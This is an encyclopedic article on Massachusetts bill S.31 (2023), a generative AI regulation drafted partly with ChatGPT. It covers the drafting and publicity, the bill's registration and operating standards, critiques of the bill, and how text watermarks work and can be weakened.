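# Massachusetts S.31 (2023), the generative AI bill drafted with ChatGPT

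## How the bill was written with ChatGPT, and the publicity it drew

Massachusetts Senate Bill 31 (S.31), a four-page bill from January 2023, would have regulated companies operating large generative AI models. Its sponsor, Senator Barry Finegold, drafted it partly with ChatGPT, one of the products it covered. The bill never received its own vote. A committee incorporated it into a broader new draft in December 2023, and that draft died at the end of 2024.

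OpenAI had released ChatGPT only in November 2022. Two months later it had more than 30 million users, according to New York Times figures cited in LexisNexis' *ChatGPT Draws State Lawmakers’ Attention to AI* (2023). The chatbot runs on a generative AI model, a machine-learning system that produces text, images or other output in response to a prompt. Such a model learns from a very large body of examples and stores what it learns in its parameters, which are numbers set during training. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size, and S.31 applied only to companies operating models with at least one billion.

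Finegold, a Democrat from Andover, had a standing interest in technology. In the 2023–24 session he chaired the Joint Committee on Economic Development and Emerging Technologies, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's profile of him. Joint committees are made up of senators and representatives, and each hears the bills on one subject. He put his name to more than fifty bills that session, by the Legislature's list, including proposals on cryptocurrency, data breaches and student privacy. S.31 went to the Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity, where he was an ordinary member, rather than the one he chaired. The Massachusetts Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2023) for 16 February lists him first among the senators on his own committee and third on the other.

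The bill has two numbers, which can confuse readers of the early coverage. A Massachusetts bill gets a docket number on filing and a bill number later, when the clerks send it to a committee. The official text, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023), lists both at the top, as Senate Docket 1827, filed on 20 January 2023, and Senate No. 31. FastDemocracy's *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023) and BillTrack50's *MA S31* (2023) both date its introduction to 16 February. By then reporters had been writing about the bill for three weeks, starting before the Senate had announced the members of the committee that would hear it.

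### The drafting

Almost everything known about the drafting comes from interviews that Finegold and his staff gave in the days after the filing. Finegold told WBZ NewsRadio, a Boston station, that his office had to tell ChatGPT some of what the bill should cover, such as the attorney general's role, risk assessments and plagiarism.

In an interview with the news site MassLive, republished as Governing's *Massachusetts Lawmaker Uses ChatGPT to Draft Bill Limiting Its Use*, Finegold said that he and his staff had to "nudge" ChatGPT with several prompts before they had a workable draft. Governing's *Lawmakers Experiment With ChatGPT to Write Bills*, which Katya Diaz wrote for a sister publication, Government Technology, gives the fullest account of the problems. ChatGPT sometimes rejected the request to draft a bill or stopped halfway through an answer. It also returned the staff's inputs in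 unhelpful ways, and it could not reliably lay out a bill in the style of the Massachusetts General Laws, the state's collected statutes.

A spokesperson told Diaz that ChatGPT had "defined a key term", expanded on the operating standards for models, and clarified how companies would register with the attorney general. Li's *State Senator drafts legislation to regulate tools like ChatGPT*, written for Boston University's student news service, quotes the same list of additions in nearly the same words. Both reports therefore repeat one statement from the office and don't corroborate each other. The list is also vague, since the bill defines two terms, "large-scale generative artificial intelligence model" and "parameter", and the office did not tell either reporter which came from ChatGPT. The office also told Axios, for *Massachusetts could rein in ChatGPT* (2023), that the program had produced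 the bill's closing disclaimer without being asked.

Finegold told Diaz that ChatGPT "got us 70 percent of what we needed", and compared it to a self-driving car, which does well on dry streets and fails in snow. His spokesperson told Li that the draft was about 70 percent of the way there "after some poking and prodding". Neither explained what the 70 percent was a percentage of. Taken literally, it describes how close the output came to a bill fit to file, which could be measured in words, provisions or hours of staff work. The figure is an impression from a sponsor who wanted to show that the tool was powerful. Reporters described ChatGPT's contribution differently. Diaz wrote that it helped with more than half of the bill, and Axios that it drafted "some of the language". Li described an AI-generated bill that needed light editing, which is hard to reconcile with a draft that was nearly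 a third short.

Finegold's office does not appear to have published its prompts or the first draft, so nobody outside the office can tell which sentences ChatGPT wrote and which the staff wrote. The interviews do indicate that people supplied the policy idea on at least three subjects, that ChatGPT put ideas into statutory wording and elaborated on them, and that the staff then revised its output. The reports of refusals and cut-off answers are somewhat more credible than the praise, because they weaken the demonstration the office was trying to give.

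### Why Finegold did it this way

The spokesperson told Li that Finegold had used ChatGPT to "illustrate its power". Finegold told MassLive that he wanted a law because, fifteen years earlier, people had not realised how influential and controversial Facebook would become, and government had failed to provide "proper guardrails". He made the same case to Diaz, adding that "we can't be late to the game". He thought rules could help OpenAI as well as protect consumers. He argued that New York City's schools, which had recently blocked ChatGPT, would not have done so if its text had carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets software recognise a model's output.

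A chatbot's ability to draft most of a usable bill is good evidence that the technology matters, but not that registration or watermarks are the right response. The Facebook comparison is about timing, so it does not show this either.

Finegold seems to have seen the bill partly as a signal to Washington. Although he was sponsoring a state bill, he told Politico's Massachusetts newsletter on the day of its committee hearing in July 2023 that the federal government should set the rules, and that a patchwork of state laws could make programs like ChatGPT "almost impossible to regulate" (Garrity and Kashinsky, 2023). Hersey (2024), in *AI tools are being asked to draft laws*, reports that he later recalled wanting to make the point that AI would enter every part of life and that federal lawmakers needed to get ahead of it.

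### The coverage, and the claim to be first

The Boston Globe ran the story on 24 January, four days after the filing. WBZ spoke to Finegold on 25 January and MassLive spoke to him on 26 January, and Axios followed on 30 January. Most of the reports led with the irony of a chatbot drafting rules for chatbots. Several people then tried ChatGPT on the bill themselves. InstaTrac, a legislative research company, had it write a one-sentence summary. Garrity and Kashinsky gave it the bill's text and asked for testimony on both sides. The testimony in favour included lines about privacy and biased systems, and the testimony against included a warning about "bureaucratic burdens that stifle innovation". They read some of this to Finegold, who thought ChatGPT had done "a pretty good job".

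Some of the coverage also called the bill a first. WBZ said nobody had used ChatGPT to help write legislation before. A Tufts Daily editorial, *Let’s be smart about regulating AI*, credited Finegold with "the first bill written using AI". MassLive made the narrower claim that it was apparently one of the first in Massachusetts.

On the public record, S.31 was the second Massachusetts bill drafted with ChatGPT. Representative Josh Cutler, a Democrat from Pembroke, also used ChatGPT to draft a bill, on AI in mental health care. Its official text, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2023), has a filing date of 16 January, four days before Finegold's. Cutler's bill later became H.1974. WBZ covered both bills in the story that made the "first time" claim, so the claim may have been about the pair. The filing dates don't show which office used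 ChatGPT first.

Cutler seems to have intervened less in drafting his bill. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had "entered a very brief query" and that the program generated the legislation he filed. The bill would have required licensed therapists to get approval from their licensing board before using AI, to tell patients and obtain their consent, and to offer treatment by a human professional instead. A licensed professional would also have had to monitor the system continuously.

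Cutler's bill would insert a single new section into chapter 123 of the General Laws, after section 36C, but the text that follows is a series of sections numbered from 1, as if it were a free-standing act. Finegold's staff had complained about ChatGPT's grasp of this format, and their own bill avoids the problem by adding a whole new chapter with its own numbered sections. Cutler's definition of artificial intelligence also lists "reinforcement learning from human feedback", a technique for training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which is strangely narrow for a bill about therapy. This doesn't prove who wrote which line, but it does suggest that the staff work on S.31 went beyond changing a few words.

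Cutler told CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts news site, that using ChatGPT was "kind of a 'gee whiz shiny object' kind of thing", but that the bill itself was "more substantive" and he thought it was necessary.

In Washington, Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a House resolution on 26 January and announced it as the first federal legislation written by AI. Unlike Finegold, he published his prompt and ChatGPT's full output, which appear in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The prompt told ChatGPT that it was Lieu and asked for a resolution supporting a focus on AI in Congress. The task demanded little. Roll Call's *Democratic House members use ChatGPT to write resolution and speech* (2023) counts 168 words in the text, and the operative clause mostly repeats the preamble. The resolution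 would have created no duties. It went to the House science committee, the last step recorded in LegiScan's *US HR66* (2023). In the same week Jake Auchincloss, a congressman from Massachusetts, read a short floor speech that ChatGPT had written.

S.31 was harder to draft than Lieu's resolution because it included definitions, duties, a registry and a means of enforcement. In March 2023 LexisNexis, whose service tracks bills in every state, found that S.31 appeared to be the only measure in the country to refer specifically to ChatGPT.

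### Laws that did pass

Other legislators later got AI-drafted text enacted. In Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of 1.3 million people, the councillor Ramiro Rosário gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt asking for a measure to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously in October 2023, and it took effect on 23 November. Jeantet and Savarese (2023), in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, report that Rosário presented the text without making a single change. However, Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the first output was incomplete because of a length limit, and that Rosário did not notice until the council's drafting office warned him. He then went back to the chatbot. Finegold's staff had the same problem with incomplete output in January.

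Rosário didn't tell his colleagues where the text came from until it was law, because he believed they would never have voted on it otherwise. Finegold had disclosed ChatGPT's use in his bill's title. When the Associated Press asked him about the Brazilian case, he said he favoured using ChatGPT to write bills "as long as it's clear".

A closer parallel is an Arizona law that also concerns AI. In 2024 Representative Alexander Kolodin used ChatGPT to define a deepfake, an AI-made impersonation, in a bill that lets political candidates seek a court order over fakes of themselves. ChatGPT wrote only that definition, which several lawyers then reviewed. KJZZ's *An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI* (2024) quotes the governor's spokesperson as saying that the governor signed the bill without knowing AI had written any of it. MultiState, a government relations company that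 tracks AI bills, considered it the first enacted law that both regulates AI and was drafted with its help.

Bill Kramer, MultiState's vice president, told KJZZ that most AI-drafted legislation until then had been a "gimmick", done for visibility and "a couple of friendly press reports". S.31 partly fits that description, as Finegold's office acknowledged when it spoke of illustrating the tool's power. It could still have been a serious proposal, but readers can judge that only from its provisions.

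Finegold had no regrets about using ChatGPT to draft the bill. "People have really responded", he told Hersey in October 2024, and he was considering using AI in his drafting again. He expected the practice to spread most in legislatures whose members have no staff. After Governor Maura Healey announced that Massachusetts would bring ChatGPT into its executive branch, the digital rights group Fight for the Future used the idea of a ChatGPT-written bill to criticize her. Its petition, *Ask Governor Maura Healey*, asks whether she used ChatGPT to write her social media bill, which the letter calls "blatantly unconstitutional".

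## What the text would have required

The Massachusetts Legislature's official text of S.31 has three sections. Section 1 would insert a new chapter, 93A½, into the General Laws directly after chapter 93A, the consumer protection law that the bill relies on for enforcement. Half numbers are normal in Massachusetts, where the ride-hailing law is *Chapter 159A1/2*. Section 2 sets the date the new chapter takes effect, and Section 3 is a disclaimer.

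The chapter opens by stating its aim of protecting "the public's safety, privacy and intellectual property rights", but its operating standards cover these unevenly. Half of the standards concern personal data. Only one, on plagiarism, addresses intellectual property. It is about people passing off a model's output as their own, and does not protect writers or artists whose work was used to train the model. No standard mentions safety, although a general duty to assess risks would presumably include it.

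### The models and companies covered

To count as a "large-scale generative artificial intelligence model" under the bill, a machine learning system must produce "text or other forms of output" and have a "capacity" of one billion parameters or more. The bill gives ChatGPT as the example. Read literally, "other forms of output" could include the rankings from a large shopping-recommendation model. The word "generative" and the ChatGPT example suggest a narrower meaning, but the bill does not define "generative" separately, so its scope is unclear.

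One billion parameters was a low threshold even in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in several sizes in 2019. S.31 would have covered the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but not the versions with 774 million and 355 million. The threshold therefore separates two models whose text people found almost equally credible. In a Cornell survey that OpenAI described at the release, people rated the credibility of text from the largest version 6.91 out of 10 and text from the 774-million version 6.72. GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, had 175 billion parameters, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

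By 2026 the same definition would have covered models that run on a phone. Gemma 4 E2B is the smallest in a family of open models that anyone can download and run. Google DeepMind lists it at 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, or 5.1 billion including large tables used only for quick lookups. *Meta's latest AI model wants to live on your PC* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop. *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) explains how PrismML compressed a 27-billion-parameter model from roughly 54 gigabytes to 3.9, small enough for an iPhone 17 Pro, by storing each parameter in little more than one bit. Such compression would not have taken a model out of the bill's scope, because the definition depends on the number of parameters, regardless of how much memory they take up.

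The bill's definition of "parameter" is looser than the usual one, which covers only the numbers set during training. S.31 includes "any variable or value used to control the operation or output" of a model. Read literally, this covers settings that a user chooses, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are and which Google DeepMind lists under "sampling parameters". This error would have had little practical effect, because a few settings would almost never push a model over the one billion threshold. A more serious problem is that the definition gives no rule for choosing between the effective and total parameter counts that Google DeepMind publishes. Gemma 4 E2B is over the threshold on both counts, but a model with 0.8 billion effective parameters and 1.2 billion in total would have been a hard case, although the word "capacity" suggests using the total.

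The duties apply to "any company operating" a covered model, and the bill defines neither "company" nor "operating". In January 2023 the obvious example was OpenAI, which had built ChatGPT and ran it for the public. A business can also run a model that someone else built. Google's *Gemma 4*, for example, announces a licence that permits commercial use and lets businesses run the models on their own premises.

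A ten-person accounting firm that downloaded Gemma 4 to summarise client letters would, in the ordinary sense of the word, be operating a model above the threshold. It would have had to register with the attorney general, give the model a watermark or an authentication process, and describe the training data and design process of a system it did not build. For the training data, it could have copied Google DeepMind's published description, which gives only broad categories such as web documents, code and images. Google might have had no obligations for that copy of the model, since it had only published the files. If the firm had used ChatGPT through OpenAI's website instead, OpenAI would more naturally have been the operator.

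S.31 has no exemption for small firms or for research. A start-up testing a model internally would have had the same duties as a company with millions of customers. A university might have fallen outside the bill because it is not a company, but a court or the attorney general would have had to decide that. The bill also doesn't limit its duties to companies with an office or customers in Massachusetts.

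### The six operating standards

Under the standard on discrimination, the model "shall not be used to engage in discrimination or bias" against people based on characteristics that state or federal law protects. The wording does not specify who is using the model. If a landlord asked a chatbot to screen out tenants of a certain religion, the landlord would be discriminating, but the company that operates the chatbot is the one that must meet the standard. S.31 does not say whether the company would have a defence if it had tried to prevent such uses.

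To prevent plagiarism, a company would have had to either program its model to put a distinctive watermark in all its text or offer an authentication process that let a user find out whether the model had produced a particular output. A company could have met the second option by storing everything its model wrote and running a web page where people could paste in a passage and search for a match. Such a page would identify only that company's output, so a teacher with a suspicious essay would have had to check several companies' pages. The teacher might not have had a right to do so, because the bill provides the check to "a user" and does not define the word. The watermark option covers only text, although the definition of a covered model includes other kinds of output. Critics questioned whether watermarks would work.

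Three standards deal with personal data:

- A company must take "reasonable security measures" to protect the data of individuals used to train the model. This wording leaves out what people type into a chatbot, unless the company later trains on it.
- It must obtain informed consent from individuals before collecting, using or disclosing their data. Here the bill does not limit the data to training data, and that breadth drew an objection from industry.
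- It must delete or de-identify individuals' data once the data is "no longer needed for the intended purpose of the model". To de-identify data is to remove whatever links it to a person. Since the company decides what its model is for, it would have had a good deal of control over when this duty applied.

The last standard requires "regular risk assessments" to identify, assess and mitigate "reasonably foreseeable risks and cognizable harms". Cognizable harms are roughly those a court would recognise. The assessments would have had to cover the company's products and services, including their design and development, so they would have started before release. The bill sets no interval, so a company could have called an assessment every five years regular. It also doesn't require the company to show the results to anyone, even as part of its registration, so the attorney general might have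 seen them only by asking for them in an investigation, unless regulations had required more.

### Registration and the public registry

Each company would have had to give the attorney general its name and contact details, a description of the model (including its capacity, training data, intended use, design process and methodologies), and information on how it collects, stores and secures data. S.31 would have required notification rather than a licence, since it gives the attorney general no power to refuse a registration or keep a model off the market pending review.

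The attorney general would have kept "a public registry of all companies registered", which could mean a list of names or the full contents of every filing. Ostberg and McAndrew (2024), two lawyers, wrote in their column *Legislation Tackles ‘Responsible Use’ of Artificial Intelligence* that it was unclear how much the public would see.

Under the state's public records law, the public could probably have seen much of what companies submitted. The law presumes that every government record is public unless a specific exemption applies, according to the Secretary of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *A Guide to the Massachusetts Public Records Law* (2022). The exemption for trade secrets covers only information that a company provides voluntarily, to help develop policy, on a promise of confidentiality. It expressly excludes information "submitted as required by law", as reproduced in Middlesex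 Community College's *Exceptions to Public Records Law*, and S.31 would have required companies to register. Even if the published registry had listed only names, a competitor or a journalist could probably have requested the descriptions of training data and design. Another exemption, for security records, might have protected the part about security practices. The ride-hailing chapter has a section on the confidentiality of drivers' and riders' identities, but S.31 has no confidentiality clause.

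### Enforcement

S.31 would have required the attorney general to adopt regulations to carry out the chapter. These could have filled many of the bill's gaps, such as how often companies must assess risks, but the bill set no deadline for adopting them.

The attorney general could "bring an action pursuant to section 4 of chapter 93A" to remedy violations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, complained in a letter to the committee that the bill did not specify what relief the attorney general could seek. CCIA (2023) quoted only the words "bring an action" and did not mention the reference to section 4, which addresses much of the complaint.

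The current statute, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4*, lets the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to stop a practice. The court can also make a company return money or property it acquired through the practice to people who suffered a loss. If the company knew or should have known it was breaking the law, the court can add a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, plus the costs of the investigation and the lawsuit. The penalty for breaching an injunction is up to $10,000 per violation. Before suing, the attorney general must normally give the company five days' notice and a chance to talk. Under the Legislature's *Section 5*, the attorney general may instead accept a written assurance that the practice will stop.

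S.31 does not define what counts as one violation, so the severity of the penalty would have depended on how a court counted them. If the court had treated a missing watermark as a single violation, the maximum penalty would have been $5,000, which is trivial for a large company. If it had counted each unmarked answer separately, the maximum for 1,000 answers would have been $5 million.

Section 4 of chapter 93A covers practices that the chapter already makes unlawful because they are unfair or deceptive, but S.31 doesn't declare that breaking its own rules is such a practice. A company could have argued that the attorney general had to prove unfairness or deception as well as a violation of the bill. The drafters were following an established formula, though. The state's data-breach law, in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 6*, has almost the same enforcement sentence. The main difference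 is that the data-breach law lets the attorney general sue under section 4 "or otherwise", which S.31 omits.

S.31 gives individuals no right to sue. It does not refer to *Section 9* of Chapter 93A, which lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $25, whichever is greater, or for two to three times the damages if the violation was wilful or knowing. Someone whose data a company had used without consent could still have sued under Section 9 if the conduct was unfair or deceptive in its own right, but a breach of S.31 alone would have been a matter for the attorney general.

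### The timetable

The new chapter would have taken effect 90 days after the act's passage. The state constitution, in the article reproduced in Trellis' *the referendum*, generally bars ordinary laws from taking effect sooner than 90 days after they become law. Companies would then have had to register within 90 days of "the effective date of this act".

If S.31 had passed and become law on 1 March 2024, the chapter would have taken effect on 30 May, and registrations would have been due by 28 August, 180 days after passage. The operating standards have no such grace period, so a company would have needed its watermark or authentication process and its consent procedures by 30 May, even if the attorney general had not yet issued regulations.

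The 180 days depend on the act and the chapter taking effect on the same date, but the bill sets a date only for the chapter. This would have mattered if legislators had declared S.31 an emergency law, since the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 1* lets an emergency law take effect immediately unless the law itself provides otherwise. The act might then have taken effect on 1 March, making registrations due on 30 May, the day the duty to register began.

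The deadline also works only for companies already in business. It would have passed before a company that launched its first model in 2025 had anything to register. The bill does not require a company to update its registration when it replaces one model with another, so much of the registry could have been out of date within a year or two.

### The disclaimer

SECTION 3 states that ChatGPT helped draft the act and attributes any errors to the human authors, not the language model. It creates no duty or defence and would not have changed how a court applied the rest of the act. It is outside chapter 93A½, so a reader who looked up that chapter in the General Laws would not have found it.

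### Errors in the coverage

S.31 would have required companies to register with the state attorney general and carry out their own risk assessments. Several published summaries differ from the bill's text. Li reported that companies would register with the district attorney's office "for regular risk assessments", but district attorneys are local prosecutors and have no role in the bill.

The most common mistake was to present the watermark as compulsory. Axios, the MassLive story that Governing republished, and *Introduced Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, all did this. All three left out the authentication process, which Li and Diaz both mentioned. Finegold may have encouraged the mistake by telling MassLive that "the most important thing is to have a watermark".

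Axios also described the bill as applying to "the country's biggest AI companies", and Diaz wrote of "the largest generative AI companies". The threshold applies to the model, not the company, so the bill could have covered a very small firm. In the same summary, which Governing carried, Diaz wrote that companies would need consent from "users". The text refers to "individuals", which includes people who have never used a chatbot but whose data a company has collected. MassLive described the discrimination standard as covering only federally protected characteristics, but the bill also includes those protected by state law.

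Ostberg and McAndrew named Senator Adam Gomez as the bill's sponsor. Gomez added his name on 10 July 2023, almost six months after Finegold filed it.

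## The objections and how well they hold

The two main published critiques of S.31 come from the trade group CCIA and a law professor. Alex Spyropoulos, who manages CCIA's policy work in the Northeast, wrote to the committee on 13 July 2023, the day of its hearing, and asked lawmakers to study AI further before considering the bill. CCIA represented an industry that would have had to pay for compliance, so it had a reason to find fault, but it also knew how large technology companies handle data.

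Andrew Sellars, a Boston University law professor who specialises in technology and intellectual property, had no obvious commercial stake. Within days of the filing, he told Li that ChatGPT's output is often "a bit vapid and a bit empty" and that he saw the same fault in the bill. He also thought its rules on discrimination and plagiarism needed more definition. His comments appear in only a few sentences of a news story, with little of his reasoning.

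Support from anyone but the bill's sponsors is hard to find. Two civil liberties groups wrote to the committee about other AI bills that month, but neither mentioned S.31. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's letter (EPIC, 2023) and the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Testimony in Support of H.64 and S.33* (2023) both back a commission to study how government uses automated decisions, for example in probation and child welfare. The Athol Daily News described S.31 in its report of the hearing but quoted no witness in favour of it. A later review by Encode Justice Massachusetts, a youth group, recommends that AI laws cover disclosure, privacy and risk assessment, all of which S.31 touched on, but it doesn't endorse the bill. Other letters may exist, since the Legislature's page for the hearing lists the bills but no testimony.

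### Enforcement and rulemaking

CCIA's complaint about vague remedies is weak, because the bill's reference to section 4 of chapter 93A answers most of it.

CCIA's complaint about rulemaking is stronger. The bill requires the attorney general to adopt regulations but gives no guidance on them. The regulations could have settled, for example, how much editing a watermark must survive, and such choices would have determined much of the cost of complying. CCIA did exaggerate when it wrote that the bill left "essentially all of the details" to the attorney general, because the bill sets the size threshold, the operating standards and the contents of a registration. CCIA asked for limits on the attorney general's discretion but didn't propose any.

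### Consent

CCIA's best objection is to the requirement that companies obtain informed consent before "collecting, using or disclosing" individuals' data. The clause applies to any company that operates a covered model and isn't limited to data used for that model. CCIA warned that it could apply to a separate product, such as email, and disrupt spam filtering.

Suppose a company runs an email service and, separately, a chatbot with 20 billion parameters. Ana has an email account with the company but has never used the chatbot. Ben, who uses another email provider, sends her a message. Before its spam filter scans the message, the company would need Ana's consent, which it could have obtained when she signed up. It would also need Ben's consent, because the message contains his name, address and words, but the company has no practical way to ask him first. A rival email company without a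 large AI model could scan the same message without asking either of them.

A court might have read the clause more narrowly, since the chapter's title and purpose are about generative models. However, the neighbouring standards on security and deletion refer to the model, so leaving it out of this clause could look deliberate. CCIA proposed limiting the clause to data "actually used" for the model, which would have fixed the email problem.

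Even with that amendment, S.31 would have had no exception for public information, a harder problem that CCIA did not raise. Developers train most AI tools on publicly available content from across the web, as Li notes. The bill also doesn't define "data" or "informed consent". For example, a forum page might have comments by 80 people that mention ten others. If "their data" includes both what people write and what others write about them, a company would need 90 consents to copy that page. Some of the 90 will have used pseudonyms, and some may have died.

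Read strictly, the clause requiring consent before collection would have made training on the open web close to impossible. Offering an opt-out would not satisfy it, because failing to opt out is not the same as consenting beforehand. A company could license text from a platform whose users had agreed to AI training, but their agreement would not cover other people they had written about. Removing personal details would not solve the problem either, because the company would have to collect the page first. If "data" meant only what customers give a company directly, the clause would be workable, but it would no longer protect most of the people whose writing goes into a model.

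Speaking generally about web scraping, Sellars told Li that the Supreme Court seemed to think it did not violate the federal anti-hacking law, though other laws, such as those on biometric privacy, could apply. S.31 would have gone much further than these laws.

### Discrimination and plagiarism

Sellars was right that the discrimination standard needs more definition. It bans "discrimination or bias" without defining either word. Suppose a chatbot writes slightly warmer job references for men than for women. That is bias in the ordinary sense, but under the standard the model "shall not be used to engage in" bias, and no user has tried to do that here. A company could not tell from the text whether it had to test for this, or how large a difference would be acceptable.

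The missing definition of plagiarism matters less, because S.31 gives preventing plagiarism as the reason for marking text and doesn't prohibit plagiarism itself. The main difficulty is that a mark shows where words came from but not whether the writer was allowed to use them. Essays written with ChatGPT would carry the same watermark whether the teacher had permitted it or forbidden it.

### How a text watermark works

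Sellars told Li that he did not see "a technical solution" for the watermark clause. CCIA wrote that watermarks might not be feasible yet, that they were "not foolproof," and that other tools could probably bypass them easily. The only evidence it cited was an article in Search Engine Journal, a marketing publication.

Researchers were already building such watermarks. According to *OpenAI's attempts to watermark AI text hit limits*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, had said in a lecture that the company was developing one and that an engineer had a working prototype. In January 2023, the month the bill was filed, *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a complete method.

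A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. The watermark adds some work before each pick:

1. The software puts the previous token through a hash function, which turns it into a number.
2. It uses that number to start a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list".
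3. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model then picks its next token as usual, with green tokens now more likely.

A bonus of 2 raises a green token's chance from 50% to 88% when the only alternative is an equally likely red token. If the red token had a 99% chance, the green token's chance rises only from 1% to about 7%. The watermark therefore has the most effect where several words would do equally well, and it seldom forces a strange choice. An earlier version in the same paper banned red tokens outright, which could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

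To check a text, a detector needs the hash function and the random number generator but not the model. It recreates the lists for each position and counts the green tokens. Someone who wrote without knowing the lists should hit green about as often as chance predicts. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and g is the number of green tokens in the text. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token passage should contain about 100 green tokens by chance. If it contains 130, the square root in the formula is about 7.1, so z is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. A university system that checked 100,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about three students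 on average. The formula is an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a way of drawing the green list that allows an exact test.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried the method on passages of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a model just large enough for S.31 to cover. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, well above the 130 in the example, and the test detected 98.4% of roughly 500 passages. Sellars's objection was therefore too strong, at least for unedited passages of that length.

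### What weakens it

Most of the failures in that experiment were passages where the model had little choice of words, often because it was reproducing memorised text. Computer code has the same problem.

A watermark is hard to detect in short text because the test score, z, rises with length. If 65% of tokens are green, as in the example, z is 0.3 times the square root of the number of tokens. A 50-token answer scores only 2.1, and a text needs about 180 tokens to reach the threshold. S.31's watermark option nonetheless applied to "all text", so even a one-word answer would have needed a watermark.

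Paraphrasing removes the signal because each green list depends on the previous token, so changing one word disturbs the check on that word and the next. If a rewrite disturbs half the positions in the 200-token example, the excess of 30 green tokens falls to about 15 and z drops to 2.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that removing their stricter watermark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of the tokens or more, even for someone who knows the lists. Doing that by hand is a lot of work, but a student can have a second chatbot reword the whole essay in seconds. CCIA's prediction about bypassing was therefore sound, although it gave weak evidence for it.

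Anyone who downloads an openly released model can leave out the green-list watermark, because it is part of the software that picks tokens, not of the model's parameters. S.31 would have put the duty on a company that runs its own copy, but not on a student running one on a laptop. Some researchers have trained models to produce a watermark without the extra software. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) mentions this approach in a survey of earlier work.

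A company could have complied with the bill despite these problems, because the bill required a model to produce text with a watermark but did not require the watermark to survive editing. A company that chose the watermark also did not have to give anyone the means to detect it. It could have marked every essay and kept the detector to itself, which would have left teachers no better able to identify generated work.

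Finegold's claim that a watermark would have kept New York's schools from blocking ChatGPT is doubtful. *Governing* reports that the schools' reasons included the chatbot's effects on learning and the accuracy of its answers, and a watermark would not make the answers more accurate.

### Logs of a model's output

The critics said little about the authentication process, the bill's alternative to a watermark. CCIA mentioned it but argued only about watermarks, and Li reports Sellars's views only on watermarks.

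A provider that keeps a searchable log of its model's outputs needs no watermark. Searching for an exact copy of a whole answer would fail after a single edit, so the provider could instead store a hash of every run of eight consecutive words. A 200-word answer contains 193 such runs. Changing one word breaks at most eight of them and leaves at least 185 matches, but changing every eighth word, 25 in total, breaks them all. The provider could search for similar meaning instead, but that would flag more people who had written a similar answer to the same question themselves.

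Unlike a watermark, a log doesn't affect the model's choice of words, and it can record predictable text such as code, although a match on a common line of code proves little. A log cannot help identify text from a copy of the model that someone else runs.

The main drawback is the risk to privacy. Answers often repeat what the user typed, so the log would hold details of people's illnesses, debts and legal disputes. Storing hashes instead of readable text reduces the harm from a leak, but someone could still paste a guessed sentence containing a person's name into the search page and learn whether the model had written it.

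The log might also have conflicted with S.31's deletion standard, since it is unclear whether checking essays is part of a chatbot's "intended purpose". If the company deleted log entries after 30 days, a teacher could not check an April essay in June.

### Text marking in law and in use

European Union law now requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way. The rule has applied to newly launched systems since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that an amendment extended the deadline for systems already on the market from August to 2 December. The code of practice is voluntary, but following it creates a presumption of compliance.

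The code addresses several of the weaknesses in S.31's clause. It exempts text under 200 tokens. It expects providers to offer a way to detect their marks, generally free of charge, and not to keep texts submitted for checking. A business that builds on another company's model can rely on that company's watermark but remains responsible for compliance. Logging is optional, whereas the first draft required it "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields. The final code asks that any logging be secure and preserve privacy, but Wilson Sonsini says it does not explain in detail how to do this.

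California's AI Transparency Act, as enacted in 2024, requires marks in AI-generated images, video and audio but not in text. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from January to August 2026.

The European rule already affects people in Massachusetts. Anthropic marks text from its newer Claude models worldwide, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). It uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which also uses a secret key to influence the choice between plausible tokens. Google uses SynthID for most of its own generated text, as Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in August 2026 that it planned to extend its marks to text, but didn't say how or when. It had reportedly held back an earlier watermarking tool because people could get around it.

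Text watermarks still have limits. Anthropic warns that heavy rewriting can defeat detection, and that text may carry a mark when Claude only proofread or translated a person's work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). A teacher who treated every mark as proof of cheating would therefore accuse some students who had written their own essays. CMOtech UK points out that a missing mark doesn't prove a person wrote the text, since another company's model may have written it. Access to the detector is also limited. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic lists selected enterprises among those with access and promises to widen it over time.

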